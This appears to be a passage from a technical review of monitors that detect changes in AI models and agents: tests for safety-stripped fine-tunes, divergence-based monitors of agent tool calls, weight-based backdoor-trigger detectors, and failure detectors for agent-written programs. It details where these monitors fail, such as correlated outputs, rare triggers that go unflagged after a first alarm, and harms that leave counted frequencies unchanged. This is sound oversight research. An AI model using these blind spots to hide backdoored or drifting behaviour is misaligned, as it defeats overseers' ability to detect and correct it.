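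Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B to remove their safety training, and saved ten altered versions of each. They gave the models public prompts designed to elicit toxic text and scored the replies with Perspective API, a Google classifier. For Llama, the test detected almost 80% of even the least altered versions within 2,000 prompts, and needed fewer prompts for larger changes. With unchanged models, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts. That result comes from only 24 repetitions, so the theorem behind the test is stronger evidence that it controls false alarms.

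An operator who wants to tolerate small changes can divide each multiplier by e^ε, which works like the allowance subtracted from a CUSUM total. With ε = 0.01, the delay in the example above rises from about 115 prompts to about 185.

The test relies on controlled queries, and its proof assumes that each new bet is independent of the money won so far. The auditor also needs replies from the original model, which may be a problem if the provider has withdrawn it. Finally, a toxicity score measures only toxicity, so it may not change if an update makes a model's medical advice worse but leaves its tone the same.

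### Tool calls and action classes

Actions are a natural choice to count when monitoring agents. RiskGate, a design from *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026), compares the last 200 tool calls and the last 300 transaction outcomes with separate baselines. It estimates these baselines from the agent's recorded behaviour by adding constants to the counts, much as the Laplace estimator does. If a group of customers has few records, RiskGate mixes the group's frequencies with the overall ones. For tool calls, the two get equal weight when the group has 300 records.

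RiskGate raises an alarm when a window's KL divergence from the baseline exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, it simulates 5,000 windows of independent draws from the baseline and takes the divergence that only 0.5% of them exceed. With one channel for tool calls and one for transactions, the chance of a false alarm at any one check is then at most 1%.

With ten classes and 200 outputs, the chi-squared approximation puts this threshold at about 0.059 nats. The coding agent's change is 0.058 nats, but sampling error adds about 0.02 nats to the average window's divergence, so roughly three in four full windows after the change would exceed the threshold. This is reasonable power for 200 outputs, which the agent produces in an hour. However, the 0.5% false-alarm rate applies to a single window, and a monitor that checks a sliding window after every output will raise a false alarm far more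 often than once in 200 hours.

Correlated outputs cause a bigger problem. If the agent repeats its last class half the time and otherwise draws a new one from the baseline, about 55% of normal windows exceed the threshold instead of 0.5%. Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge that repeat customers, daily patterns and bursts make real streams correlated. They offer a correction for a separate test of bias between customer groups, but the threshold for tool calls still assumes independence.

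Windows of this length may also fill too slowly for some agents. Marín and Chaudhary cite a simulation in which agents began to drift after a median of 73 interactions. If each interaction involves a single tool call, the median agent starts to drift before the first window is full, and a baseline learned from that agent could already include the drift. They leave empirical evaluation to future work, so the design has no measured detection rate.

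De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), of Santander's AI laboratory, simulated detection with eight action classes, one of them prohibited, in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*. At each of 300 steps, a monitor sampled 400 decisions and compared their class frequencies with a fixed reference using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint. The JSD never exceeds ln 2, even if one distribution gives some class zero probability. The monitor's index is 1 − JSD/ln 2, so an exact match gives 1.

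If the coding agent's network use quadrupled, this index would fall only to 0.983. A monitor could still detect the drop with 400 outputs, because sampling error alone lowers the index by about 0.004 on average.

In the simulation, the agents first changed how often they took permitted actions, and only later took more prohibited ones. The researchers counted a violation when prohibited actions reached 10% of decisions, and compared the index with a monitor that tracked only prohibited actions. Both had thresholds that allowed a false alarm in at most 5% of normal episodes. The index raised an alarm a median of 65 steps before the violation, compared with 12 for the simpler monitor.

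This advantage comes largely from how the simulation was built. The change in permitted actions lasted 70 steps before prohibited actions began to rise, so any monitor that reacted to it would have given early warning. If prohibited actions had risen first, tracking that one class would probably have been faster. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues call the result a demonstration of the mechanism and warn that the index may miss harms that leave the chosen frequencies unchanged. The reference came from the simulation's settings rather than live traffic, and the sampled decisions appear to be independent.

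### Hidden triggers

A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. Controlled queries that lack the trigger can give normal results indefinitely. Live traffic will contain the trigger if someone uses the backdoor, but perhaps only once.

To detect backdoors, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, compare a fine-tuned model's weights with those of the model it came from and find the directions in which the weights changed most. For each input, the monitor measures how closely the model's internal activity aligns with each direction. It records the smallest and largest values so far for each direction, and flags an input with a value outside that range.

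This monitor learns its baseline online, from the stream it checks. If n inputs are exchangeable, the latest has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum in a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. Zhong and Raghunathan use 40 directions per layer, so a 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, and the bound falls to 1% only after the monitor has seen 256,000 normal inputs.

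The measured results were much better than this bound suggests. After calibration on two public collections of conversations, the monitor flagged between 93% and 100% of backdoor uses in nine setups, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. These rates are for the first time a trigger appears. The monitor widens its range after every flag, so it may not flag the same trigger again, just as a surprisal monitor scores a class as less surprising after one occurrence.

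Rare triggers are hard to find even with access to the model's internal activity. In one case study, researchers applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation in data, to a poisoned model's activity. The method separated the triggered prompts from the others when there were 313 of them, but failed when there were only ten. An output monitor has less information, and a company that rents a model through an API can't use this method at all because it requires access to the model's weights.

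### Harmful and harmless changes

Detecting that something has changed is often easier than detecting a failure. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had AI agents, mainly OpenAI's Codex, write programs for five tasks, including playing arcade games and managing a simulated online service. The researchers then changed the environment, for example by making the divers in a submarine game swim away from the player. They counted a program as failing if it kept less than half of its original performance.

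They gave the records of each run to several detectors. Some of the programs contained checks that the agents had written themselves. A simple outcome rule raised an alarm when a program's success count fell below half its normal average. A general monitor learned the usual ranges of many recorded statistics from 20 normal runs of each program, and raised an alarm when a run left these ranges. A detector missed a failure if it raised an alarm in fewer than half of the ten runs. For the Codex programs that contained checks, the results were:

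| Task | Failures | Missed by program's own checks | Missed by outcome rule | Missed by general monitor | Working programs flagged by general monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest (submarine game) | 168 | 52% | 7% | 5% | 69% |
| Kangaroo (platform game) | 22 | 55% | 9% | 18% | 58% |
| Online service | 25 | 64% | 8% | 0% | 52% |
| AppWorld (daily reports) | 28 | 89% | not available | 61% | 40% |

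The last column covers programs that still worked after the environment changed. In the first three tasks, the general monitor raised false alarms in at most 3% of runs without a change, so its baseline was accurate enough, but it also reacted to harmless changes. The outcome rule flagged at most 11% of the working programs in these tasks and missed few failures. Counting successes therefore works better than tracking many statistics at once when success is visible.

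In AppWorld, a program can't observe whether its report is correct. The general monitor missed most failures there because they involved changes in formats, identities and nested data, which it didn't record. In the fifth task, a survival game called Craftax, the monitor raised alarms on 68% of normal days, which made it useless there.

In the submarine game, a check missed a complete failure. One program checked that reaching a diver increased the number of divers on board. Once the divers swam away, the submarine never reached any, so the program rescued nobody, but the check never failed. Cao and colleagues also tried learning the normal range of how often each check failed, but this still missed 61% of the failures. When they included how often each check succeeded, they missed 15%, with false alarms in 4% of unchanged runs. An output monitor should similarly treat the disappearance of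 a common class as evidence of an anomaly.

All of these baselines come from normal runs recorded in advance, not from the live stream. The general monitor learns its ranges from complete runs, so those ranges probably already reflect much of the dependence between steps within a run.

Whether alarms about harmless change are acceptable depends on how much value responding to them loses. Cao and colleagues replayed 48 ten-day deployments of the online service in which the environment had changed, and allowed an alarm to start one repair session. The general monitor started a session in 83% of the deployments, and the programs' own checks did so in 42%. If a session loses as much value as the program normally produces in one day, deployments with the general monitor kept 81% of their normal value, compared with 70% for those that relied on the programs' own checks. The general monitor was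 better until the loss per session reached 3.7 days of work.
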